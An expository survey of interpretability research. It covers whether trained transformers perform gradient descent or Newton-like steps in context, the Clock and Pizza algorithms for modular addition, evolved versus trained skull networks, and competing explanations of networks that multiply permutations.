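In the worked example, each step leaves a fifth of the error in the first hidden weight but four fifths of the error in the second. A larger step would reduce the second error faster, but the first error grows once η/N exceeds 0.5. The loss curves four times as sharply in one direction as in the other. This ratio is called the condition number, and plain gradient descent is slow when it is high.

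Trained networks with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain steps. von Oswald and colleagues could describe their behaviour with a variant they called GD++, in which every layer changes the inputs as well as the labels:

x → x − γ Σ x_i (x_i·x)

With γ = 1/7, the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) become (6/7, 0) and (0, 6/7), and the query becomes (3/7, 6/7). The two inputs now have the same length, so one step size works for both directions. If the first layer makes this change along with its usual step, and the second layer uses a step size of 49/36, the prediction rises from 1 to 2. This value of γ works for this prompt, but a trained layer has to use one value for all prompts, so it can only even out the curvature on average.

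When the network applied one layer twice, its outputs matched two steps of GD++ almost perfectly, and its weights matched too. For five separate layers, getting a similar match in outputs required tuning ten numbers, a learning rate and a γ for each layer. The simple correction for scale also no longer kept the loss from rising when the trained weights were blended with the construction. The evidence about what each layer computes is therefore weaker for the five-layer network than for the single layer.

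Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that the whole comparison should be with a different family of methods. The exact solution of the regression is w = S⁻¹ Σ y_i x_i, where S = Σ x_i x_iᵀ collects information about the inputs. Iterative Newton's method improves an estimate M of the inverse S⁻¹ by the rule

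M_new = 2M − MSM

Because I − M_new S = (I − MS)², each iteration squares the remaining error. If M starts at 0.2 times the identity matrix in the worked example, four fifths of the second weight is missing at first, as it is after one gradient step. Five Newton iterations reduce the missing fraction to 0.8³², less than 0.1 per cent, while five more gradient steps reduce it to 0.8⁶, about 26 per cent. From this start, k Newton iterations give exactly the same answer as 2^k gradient steps.

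Fu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer with softmax attention, 12 layers and eight heads per layer on prompts of up to 40 examples, with 20 numbers in each input. To measure progress at each layer, they froze the network and trained a linear readout on each layer's activations. They then found how many Newton iterations, and how many gradient steps, gave errors most similar to each layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced by about three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some individual layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

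A harder test used inputs with a condition number of 100 and steep directions that differed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed rescaling of the inputs would help. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still performed like 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on the easier data. This is strong evidence that the layers in this network do not each perform one plain inner step of gradient descent.

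The evidence for Newton's method specifically is weaker. Fu and colleagues say only that the network approximates "some second-order method", since BFGS, a related algorithm, also advanced in step with the layers. They compared how quickly predictions improve, and a readout trained on a layer's activations doesn't reveal how the layer produced them. They do prove that a transformer can run Newton's method, but their construction performs one iteration per layer and needs eight extra layers for setup and readout. With 12 layers it would complete four iterations, whereas the trained network matched 21, so training must have found a different solution. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives another construction, in which two layers of linear attention perform one Newton iteration for inverting a matrix.

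The two groups disagreed less than it seemed. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov et al., 2024) proved that GD++ with suitable settings converges at the same kind of rate as Newton's method. "Gradient descent with a curvature correction" and "a second-order method" can therefore describe the same procedure, at least in linear transformers.

Vladymyrov and colleagues also proved that the prediction slot in every layer of a linear transformer is a linear function of the original query, whatever the transformer's weights are. We can therefore describe each layer as holding the weights of a regression model, even in an untrained network. Training determines only how these regression weights change from layer to layer. When the researchers trained networks on prompts with different amounts of noise in the labels, the networks learned an algorithm that outperformed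 GD++. The algorithm included a term resembling momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward, and it rescaled the labels according to the noise.

### Language models and the untrained control

In 2023, Dai and colleagues made a much stronger claim about language models trained on ordinary text. They argued that examples in a prompt affect the model as if its weights had been trained further on those examples, which is called finetuning. The inner model would then be the language model itself, with all its layers, instead of a small regression represented in the activations.

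*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the evidence with the same 1.3-billion-parameter model. Dai and colleagues had measured how a layer's attention output changes when examples are added to the prompt, and how it changes when the model is finetuned on those examples instead. They compared the two changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. But they scaled each output to length one before subtracting to find the changes. Deutch and colleagues show that two unrelated random changes can then score 0.25, because the original output no longer cancels in the subtraction.

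Deutch and colleagues corrected this and, as a control, ran the same comparison on a network with random weights. Such a network cannot learn in context, so a high score for it can't reflect an algorithm learned in training. They also measured changes in the attention scores before the softmax. The columns below are text classification datasets.

| What changes | Network | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
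|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention output | Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention scores | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention scores | Untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

On attention outputs, the untrained network did at least as well as the trained one on four of the five datasets, and the averages are almost equal. These similarities are therefore not evidence that the network learned gradient descent. On attention scores, however, the trained network did better on three datasets, by a wide margin on SST5, so training does seem to add something there. What it adds could be something other than gradient descent, and the similarity is modest.

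A separate objection is that information reaches the layers in a different order during finetuning than when a transformer reads a prompt. When the transformer reads a prompt, layer 5 receives information only from the layers before it. In finetuning, the gradient for layer 5 starts from the error at the final output and passes back through all the later layers. A single pass through the network can't give layer 5 that information, a constraint that Deutch and colleagues call layer causality.

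Deutch and colleagues tried a version of finetuning that respects this constraint: each layer predicts the next token using the model's final output table, and updates from its own error alone. This raised the average similarity across six datasets from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. The gains are consistent with a weaker link between in-context learning and gradient descent, but the similarities remain low, and the researchers could not rule out that the gains came from side effects, such as the method's larger updates.

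*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The two responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The result about order is easier to answer because, as Deutch and colleagues point out, gradient descent ignores order only when it uses all the examples at once, and is sensitive to it when it takes them one at a time.

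None of this applies to the regression experiments, where attention can directly compute the gradient of the inner model, a single linear rule, so layer causality poses no problem. A small transformer trained on linear regression can learn to perform an inner step in each layer, usually with corrections that make it faster than plain gradient descent. But those transformers were trained only on prompts made of examples, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning from ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain "only a limited part of a complex process". The claim that each layer of a large language model performs an inner step needs its own evidence, which the construction and the similarity scores don't provide.

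### The hypothesis in 2025 and 2026

A more general version of the idea appeared in 2025. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect of examples in a prompt is always equivalent to a change in the feed-forward weights. Let a be the attention output for the query alone, a_C the output when the examples are present, and W the first feed-forward matrix. If

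ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

then (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C, so a network with altered weights and no examples computes the same thing. With single numbers, W = 3, a = 2 and a_C = 5 give ΔW = 4.5, and both sides equal 15. The formula as written is for a block without residual connections, and the researchers extend it to blocks that have them.

ΔW changes as more of the prompt arrives, and Dherin and colleagues write each change as a step of gradient descent. They also state that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way, by defining a loss at each step whose gradient produces the change. The result holds for every prompt and all weights, including those of an untrained network, so it can't show what training has taught a layer. Their experiments are more informative. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from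 finetuning on the same examples. The natural control would be to repeat this comparison with an untrained network.

Theoretical work from 2026 still treats which algorithm a trained transformer uses as an open question, even for regression. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, says that attention layers can resemble optimisation steps and asks which of several algorithms a trained transformer emulates. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) describes the solvers in earlier work as basically gradient descent, with one partial exception. It suggests that gradient descent keeps appearing because solving a regression requires a division, which gradient descent can approximate by repeated multiplication and addition, and attention does both easily.

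Layer normalisation offers another way to divide. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses it to construct a transformer that outputs the least-squares answer without iterating. According to the paper, the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent is "still unclear". Its own construction was no better at predicting what training produces. The trained network used an additional mechanism to improve its fit, and in one run it may not have used normalisation for the division at all.

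A network trained to imitate gradient descent may learn a variant of it instead. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a single transformer layer trained to match the output of a gradient descent step on a classification task. The layer cannot match this output exactly. The paper proves that training instead leads the layer to normalised gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before taking the step.

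## Two algorithms for the same sum: modular addition

Modular addition allows a sharper comparison than regression, where it was hard to tell which procedure the networks used. Researchers have reverse-engineered networks trained on modular addition and described two complete algorithms, each with its own formula for the network's output.

Addition modulo p works like adding hours on a clock, with the count returning to 0 after p − 1. On a twelve-hour clock, where 12 counts as 0, 8 + 6 = 14 becomes 2. A network for this task receives the numbers a and b as tokens. Nothing in the tokens indicates that 7 comes after 6, so the network has to learn the order of the numbers from examples. It computes a score, called a logit, for each candidate answer c and outputs the one with the highest logit.

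There are only p² possible pairs, so researchers usually train on some of them and test on the rest. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* reports that a member of an OpenAI team went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run on addition modulo 97. The network had memorised its training pairs and was failing on the others, but as the run continued it suddenly began to answer them correctly. The team named this delayed improvement grokking and reported it in January 2022. When they projected the network's internal representations of the numbers onto a plane, the numbers formed a circle.

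### Adding angles

A circle can represent the number a by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. The embedding of a is then

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa)

With k = 1, the numbers are in their usual order, as on a clock face. With p = 59 and k = 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before it.

Adding the angles adds the numbers modulo p, because a full turn changes nothing. The network has coordinates instead of angles, so it needs the usual addition formulas:

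cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It can then compare the result with each candidate by taking the dot product with (cos wc, sin wc), which gives the logit

Q_clock = cos w(a + b − c)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with k = 1, w is 30°, so 8 lies at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 lies at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The formulas combine these into (0.5, 0.87), which is the point for 2, at 60°. The logit for 2 is 1, and the logits for its neighbours 1 and 3 are 0.87.

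Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this algorithm, later called the Clock, in a one-layer transformer they had trained on 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 113 (*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). The input is a, b and an equals sign, and the answer appears at the equals sign. Of 56 possible frequencies, the embedding table had sizeable components at only six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

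In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough to identify the correct answer, but its margin over some other candidates would be tiny. At frequency 14, a candidate 8 places away from the correct answer gets a logit of 0.998. At frequency 35, the same candidate gets −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. A candidate 16 places away still gets high logits at both frequencies, 0.99 and 0.96, but frequency 52 gives it −0.65.

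In support of this account, a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. The output weights use ten directions in the feed-forward activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only those directions, the loss fell by half. When they removed them, it rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, worse than random guessing. Four more networks, trained from other seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

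### How attention can multiply

The products in the addition formulas are the difficult part, because a linear layer can't multiply one input by another. Attention can, because the attention weights and the values both depend on the input and a head multiplies them together. In this network the equals sign attends almost entirely to a and b. If its weight on a is A, its weight on b is 1 − A. With v for the values after the output matrix, the head's output is

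A·v(a) + (1 − A)·v(b) = ½(v(a) + v(b)) + (A − ½)(v(a) − v(b))

Nanda and colleagues found that A − ½ was close to γ(cos wa − cos wb) for some constant γ, apart from a shift in the angles. Suppose the values include the sine coordinate of the embedding. The last term then contains

γ(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb) = γ(½ sin 2wa + ½ sin 2wb − sin w(a+b))

The sine of the summed angle has appeared, along with two terms that later weights have to remove.

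Only two of the four heads did this, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two had almost identical values, and their weights on a added up to 1 for every input, so their combined output was v(a) + v(b), which involves no multiplication. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the feed-forward part of this network. Nanda and colleagues credit the addition formulas to the attention and feed-forward parts jointly, and attention does only part of the multiplication even in the network that gave rise to the Clock.

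### Averaging instead

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59 on 80 per cent of the input pairs. Model B had ordinary attention. Model A had constant, uniform attention, so its attention layer could add the embeddings but not multiply them. Both models learned circular embeddings and solved the task.

Half the sum of two embeddings is the midpoint between them. The standard formulas for cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y give

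½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The second pair of brackets contains a point on the circle at half the summed angle. The factor in front shortens the vector and, if negative, also reverses its direction.

For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210° and 0.87 from the centre. The answer 2 has the angle 60°, and its line runs through the centre at half that angle, 30°. Since 210° is directly opposite 30°, the midpoint lies on this line. So does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2 modulo 12. For example, the midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30° and the one for 7 + 7 is at 210°. The lines for all the answers divide the disc into slices, and finding the answer means finding the slice that contains the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Pizza.

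Both ends of a line stand for the same answer, so the network has to ignore the sign, and an absolute value does that. Two ReLU neurons can compute one, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Write the midpoint as (x, y) = r(cos t, sin t), with r = cos(w(a−b)/2) and t = w(a+b)/2. Then

|x| − |y| = |r|(|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ |r| cos 2t

because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly follows a cosine wave of twice the frequency. The same operation on axes turned by 45° gives

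(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |r| sin 2t

Since 2t = w(a+b), the network now has the summed angle, and nothing has multiplied a by b. The dot product with (cos wc, sin wc) gives

Q_pizza = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

In the example, the two expressions equal 0.32 and 0.61. The point with these coordinates lies at about 63°, which is close to the angle for the answer 2 (60°) and well away from the angle for the answer 3 (90°).

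Trained networks use a finer approximation with many more neurons. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling of the angle by checking every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons of a constant-attention transformer produce it. Each neuron measures the midpoint along a direction set by an angle φ, applies the ReLU, and adds to the logits a wave shifted by 2φ. If the neurons' angles are spread evenly round the circle, their sum approximates an integral:

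∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c)

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral over a full turn by 3 to 5 per cent. They also trained 150 other networks. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights had the same main frequency. In 78 of those 100, the outgoing angle was close to twice the incoming angle at all the main frequencies. The same doubling occurs in the two-layer networks without attention that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*.

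### Opposite pairs

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is a weakness when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. On the twelve-hour circle, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Their sums are different, 8 and 10, but a later layer can't produce different outputs from the same point. In the formula, the factor is |cos 90°| = 0 for both pairs, so every candidate gets a logit of zero. A Clock doesn't have this problem, because its logits don't depend on a − b.

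With a prime modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs come close. The three main circles of Model A had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the circle with frequency 17, where the factor is only 0.03, but the factors on the other two circles are 0.53 and 0.34. The network adds the logits from all its circles, so those two can determine the answer when the first contributes very little.

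Zhong and colleagues found a second remedy in Model A. For each main circle, the embeddings contained another with twice the frequency, which they call an accompanying pizza. On this circle the midpoint is

cos w(a−b) · (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b))

It already has the full summed angle, so no doubling is needed. With its sign reversed, this circle contributes

−cos w(a−b) · cos w(a + b − c)

to the logits. On the twelve-hour clock, doubling the angles puts both 1 and 7 at 60°, where their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible, and the contribution is largest for c = 8. Likewise 2 and 8 meet at 120°, and the contribution is largest for c = 10. The drawback is that it counts against the correct answer when a and b are equal or close together. At half strength, though, the two kinds of circle balance well. The correct answer's logit is then |cos(w(a−b)/2)| − ½ cos w(a−b), which stays between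 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, whereas the Pizza formula alone can give anything from 0 to 1.

This balance can make a Pizza network's outputs look like a Clock's. In the constant-attention network of Yip and colleagues, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the complete logits, and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent. When they split the ReLU into a linear part and an absolute value, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the absolute value's contribution, and the Clock formula 85 per cent. The difference came from the neurons' smaller components at twice their main frequency. In the fully trained Model A, the circles at doubled frequencies mattered little, since accuracy was still 99.7 per cent without them. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that weight decay had pruned them. Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 2, which may be why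 the doubled frequencies kept a larger role in their network.

### The measurements

Zhong and colleagues used several measures to tell the algorithms apart. One is gradient symmetry, the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. These gradients describe how the logit responds to small changes in each embedding. A Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical. A Clock multiplies the embeddings, so the gradient for a depends on b and the gradient for b depends on a. For 8 and 6 on the twelve-hour circle, the two gradients of an ideal Clock point in directions 60° apart.

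Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference alone almost determines the logit, as the Pizza formula predicts.

| Measure | Model A, constant attention | Model B, ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
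| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the first three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

These figures identify Model A as the Pizza and Model B as the Clock, although one sentence in the paper swaps the labels.

Gradient symmetry is weaker evidence for the Pizza than it looks. With constant attention, everything after the attention layer depends only on the sum of the embeddings and on what the residual connection carries directly from the last token. This makes the gradients nearly symmetric whatever algorithm the feed-forward part uses. High symmetry rules out the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues say, but positive evidence for the Pizza has to come from the logits.

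*The Clock and the Pizza* isolates circles to get clearer logits, replacing the embedding table with a version that keeps only two of its main directions. With its largest circle alone, Model A was right on 32.8 per cent of pairs, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy didn't vary with a − b. For each of Model A's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99.2 per cent of the variance in all 59³ logits, and the Clock formula about 75.5 per cent. The formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and over all inputs the Clock formula would explain about 81 per cent of the variance even in a perfect Pizza, so the 75.5 per cent doesn't mean that Model A is three quarters Clock.

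The accuracy with three circles is less certain than it looks in the table, because the paper also gives 99.7 per cent for what seem to be the same three circles and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Either way, a single circle gives the wrong answer for most pairs, while several together give the right answer for nearly all of them.

### Attention strength and width

Model A and Model B are the ends of a scale. Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention by using the attention pattern

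M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where M is the pattern that the head computes, J is a table of ones, and α, the attention rate, runs from 0 for Model A to 1 for Model B. They trained many one-layer networks with different attention rates and kept those that answered every held-out pair correctly. Among the networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly gave Pizzas and high ones mostly gave Clocks, with a clear switch in between.

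When Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width between 32 and 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock instead of the Pizza. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. If so, a wide enough network could learn the Pizza even with ordinary attention. They trained networks of width 1,024 at full attention and, after several tries, got one with a gradient symmetry of 99.5 per cent and a distance irrelevance of 0.16. The architecture did not force the gradients to be symmetric, so this network is better evidence than Model A that training can lead to the Pizza rather than the Clock.

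A network near the switch between the two algorithms can use both, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. In one run at full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded.

Small changes to the architecture also matter. In networks without attention, Zhong and colleagues either added the two embeddings or concatenated them before the first feed-forward layer. Concatenation produced circular embeddings less often and generally led to a very high distance irrelevance. Both architectures can express addition modulo 59, and both were trained on the same data.

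### What the circle leaves open

Circles turn up in many studies of modular addition. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven and calls the pattern a robust regularity. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) measured how much of the embedding table lies in its five strongest frequencies and found 98.5 per cent for a transformer and about 75 per cent for networks without attention, though it trained only one network of each kind for this test. Zhong and colleagues applied a strict criterion to many more runs and found circular embeddings in only 34 per cent of their successful one-layer transformers and in 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. According to Quanta Magazine, the team has not been able to work out what those networks do.

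The existence of a circular solution does not explain why training finds it, as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out. A partial explanation, for two-layer networks, comes from He and colleagues. Every neuron in their networks starts with small random components at all frequencies. They prove that the component with the largest starting size and the best match between incoming and outgoing angles grows fastest, until it dominates the neuron. The starting weights therefore determine each neuron's dominant frequency, which fits the finding that the main frequencies change with the seed.

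Where a circle appears, it shows that the network stores numbers as angles, but not what the next layer does with them. Model A and Model B both score about 99.8 per cent on Zhong and colleagues' measure of circularity, so an analyst who looked only at the embeddings would describe both the same way. On Zhong and colleagues' account, the attention layer of Model B multiplies coordinates, whereas that of Model A adds them and the feed-forward part then doubles the angle. A linear probe placed between the two parts could distinguish an ideal Clock from an ideal Pizza. It would find cos w(a+b) after the Clock's attention layer but not after the Pizza's, where the activations contain only separate waves in a and in b.

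A network doesn't necessarily use every nonlinear step in its layers. One of the networks without attention had two ReLU steps. Zhong and colleagues traced its Pizza algorithm through the weights and found that the first ReLU produced the absolute values. Most of the numbers reaching the second ReLU were already positive, so it changed little. When they deleted it, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell slightly.

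Whether Clock and Pizza count as different algorithms depends on how finely one describes their steps. Liu said that the networks differ in "how they leverage these sines and cosines", but McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm.

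## When two networks count as computing the same thing

Two networks have the same input–output behaviour if they give the same answer to every input. They run the same algorithm if they also reach the answer through the same steps, and they share an implementation if the same weights and neurons carry out those steps. The neuroscientist David Marr similarly distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

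On a small task, researchers can check whether two networks behave the same way by trying every input. Their algorithms are harder to compare, because what counts as a step depends on who is describing it. McCracken and colleagues give the example of breadth-first search, which explores a set of linked points by visiting all the neighbours of a point before moving on to their neighbours. One program may keep its points in a linked list and another in a queue, so their machine code will differ even though both perform breadth-first search.

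### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also draw the activations of any neuron as a picture.

One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm made new ones by altering the parents' networks. The site set no target, and people followed whatever interested them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network as an ordinary layered one that computes exactly the same thing. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce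 the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained copy is a patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output. When the researchers varied one weight at a time in the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. Varying single weights in the copy produced only meaningless distortions.

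Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network uses separate mechanisms to draw the two halves of the face, although one could draw both. It is entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed target tends to produce such representations, including in large language models, and that these make models worse at generalising, inventing and learning new things.

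Neurons can look disorderly because the network uses unusual coordinates, as with the matrix inserted between two linear layers. To check for this, the researchers looked at the main directions of variation in each layer instead of single neurons, and moved the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The copy still looked disorganised, and the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways.

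However, the evidence is limited to three Picbreeder images, and the paper shows only a selection of the weight changes, though the researchers published them all. Each target was also the evolved network's own output, so there was certain to be a compact way to draw it. It is also unclear whether gradient descent is the cause. When Woolley and Stanley gave Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm fixed target images in 2011, it produced much larger networks than the originals, which suggests that a fixed target may matter more.

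Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models consists mainly of inconsistent answers. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 does not make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues reply that a model can answer everything correctly and still be fractured inside, like the copied skull. If so, correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside the model.

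The skull networks show that two networks with the same architecture and behaviour can respond differently to changes in their weights. This matters to anyone who wants to edit a network or train it further.

### Multiplying permutations

Nobody has a formula for how either skull network works, but researchers have proposed formulas for networks that learn to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Addition modulo p is one example. Another is the permutations of some objects, combined by doing one after the other.

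Two teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, to combine permutations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained their networks by representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a, in such a way that

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

On their account, the embeddings contain ρ(a) and ρ(b), and the hidden layer computes ρ(ab). The network then scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, and it is highest when c = ab. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the Clock's logit.

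Three cards are enough for an example. Let b swap the last two cards and a swap the first two. Doing b and then a turns ABC into ACB and then into CAB. The corresponding matrices, with rows separated by slashes, are

ρ(a) = (0 1 0 / 1 0 0 / 0 0 1) and ρ(b) = (1 0 0 / 0 0 1 / 0 1 0)

and their product is (0 0 1 / 1 0 0 / 0 1 0). Its top row has a 1 in the third column because the third card ends up first. With these matrices, the trace counts the places where a candidate has the same card as CAB. CAB itself scores 3, the arrangements ACB, BAC and CBA score 1, and ABC and BCA score 0.

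Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except for a one-dimensional representation that records whether a permutation is even or odd. They used cosets to explain the networks instead. A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, such as the two permutations that leave card A in first place. Combining each of its members with the same element of the group gives a coset, such as the two permutations that put A in second place.

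On this account, neurons test which cosets the answer belongs to. To test whether A ends up second, a network can compare x, the place where b puts A, with y, the place from which a takes the card it moves to second. A ends up second exactly when x and y are equal. In the example both are 1. One neuron can compute ReLU(x − y) and another ReLU(y − x), and both outputs are zero only if x and y are equal. A positive output from either neuron lets the network rule out every candidate with A in second place. For first place the numbers are 1 and 2, so one neuron fires and rules out ABC and ACB. Nine such tests, one for each pairing of card and place, leave only CAB.

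If each failed test takes one point from every candidate it rules out, CAB loses no points, ACB, BAC and CBA lose two each, and ABC and BCA lose three each. The resulting scores equal the trace scores minus 3, so we can't tell from the outputs which account is right. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between traces and the number of cosets that two elements share.

Experiments inside the networks are more informative. In 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on six, over 99 per cent of the neurons met Stander and colleagues' criterion for responding to cosets, and most gave almost the same value throughout each coset. If pairs of neurons test whether two numbers differ, an absolute value should work even better, because it performs the whole test at once. When the researchers replaced every ReLU in the five-object networks with an absolute value,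 accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They point out that the explanation based on representations gives no reason to expect this result.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. Each matrix of the representation permutes a small set of vectors. For three cards, these vectors would be the corners of an equilateral triangle, and in a network trained on permutations of four objects, the researchers found the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron's weight for a permutation depends on where the permutation sends a particular corner, measured as a position along a fixed line. Permutations that send that corner to the same place form a coset, so the weight is constant on each coset. The weight is also a weighted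 sum of the entries of ρ, so an analyst who looks for representations will find one. In the card example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are the positions of the triangle's corners along such a line, plus a constant shift.

The dispute was therefore only partly about vocabulary. In Wu and colleagues' formula, each hidden neuron takes one number from each input, adds them and applies a ReLU. Stander and colleagues were right that this is not how one would multiply two matrices.

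Wu and colleagues also tested each explanation by writing a program that uses it to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a given network. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong. For permutations of five objects, the program ran three times faster than trying every input, and with the new explanation it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The test has not confirmed the new explanation for the other 55 per cent of networks, though a weak guarantee doesn't prove an explanation false.

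*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the account by representations. It extends their work on modular addition to every finite group, and proves that, from almost any random start, each neuron ends up using a single irreducible representation (one that contains no smaller representation) and its complex conjugate. The neuron's coefficients for that representation form a matrix of rank one, which is a column multiplied by a row. The networks in the proof square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and they train on every pair of elements. The theorem doesn't require the weights to be constant on cosets, so that pattern may depend on the ReLU.

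### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues try to use cosets to give a single description of modular addition that covers both the Clock and the Pizza. They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be in the coset 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and in the coset 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both is 10.

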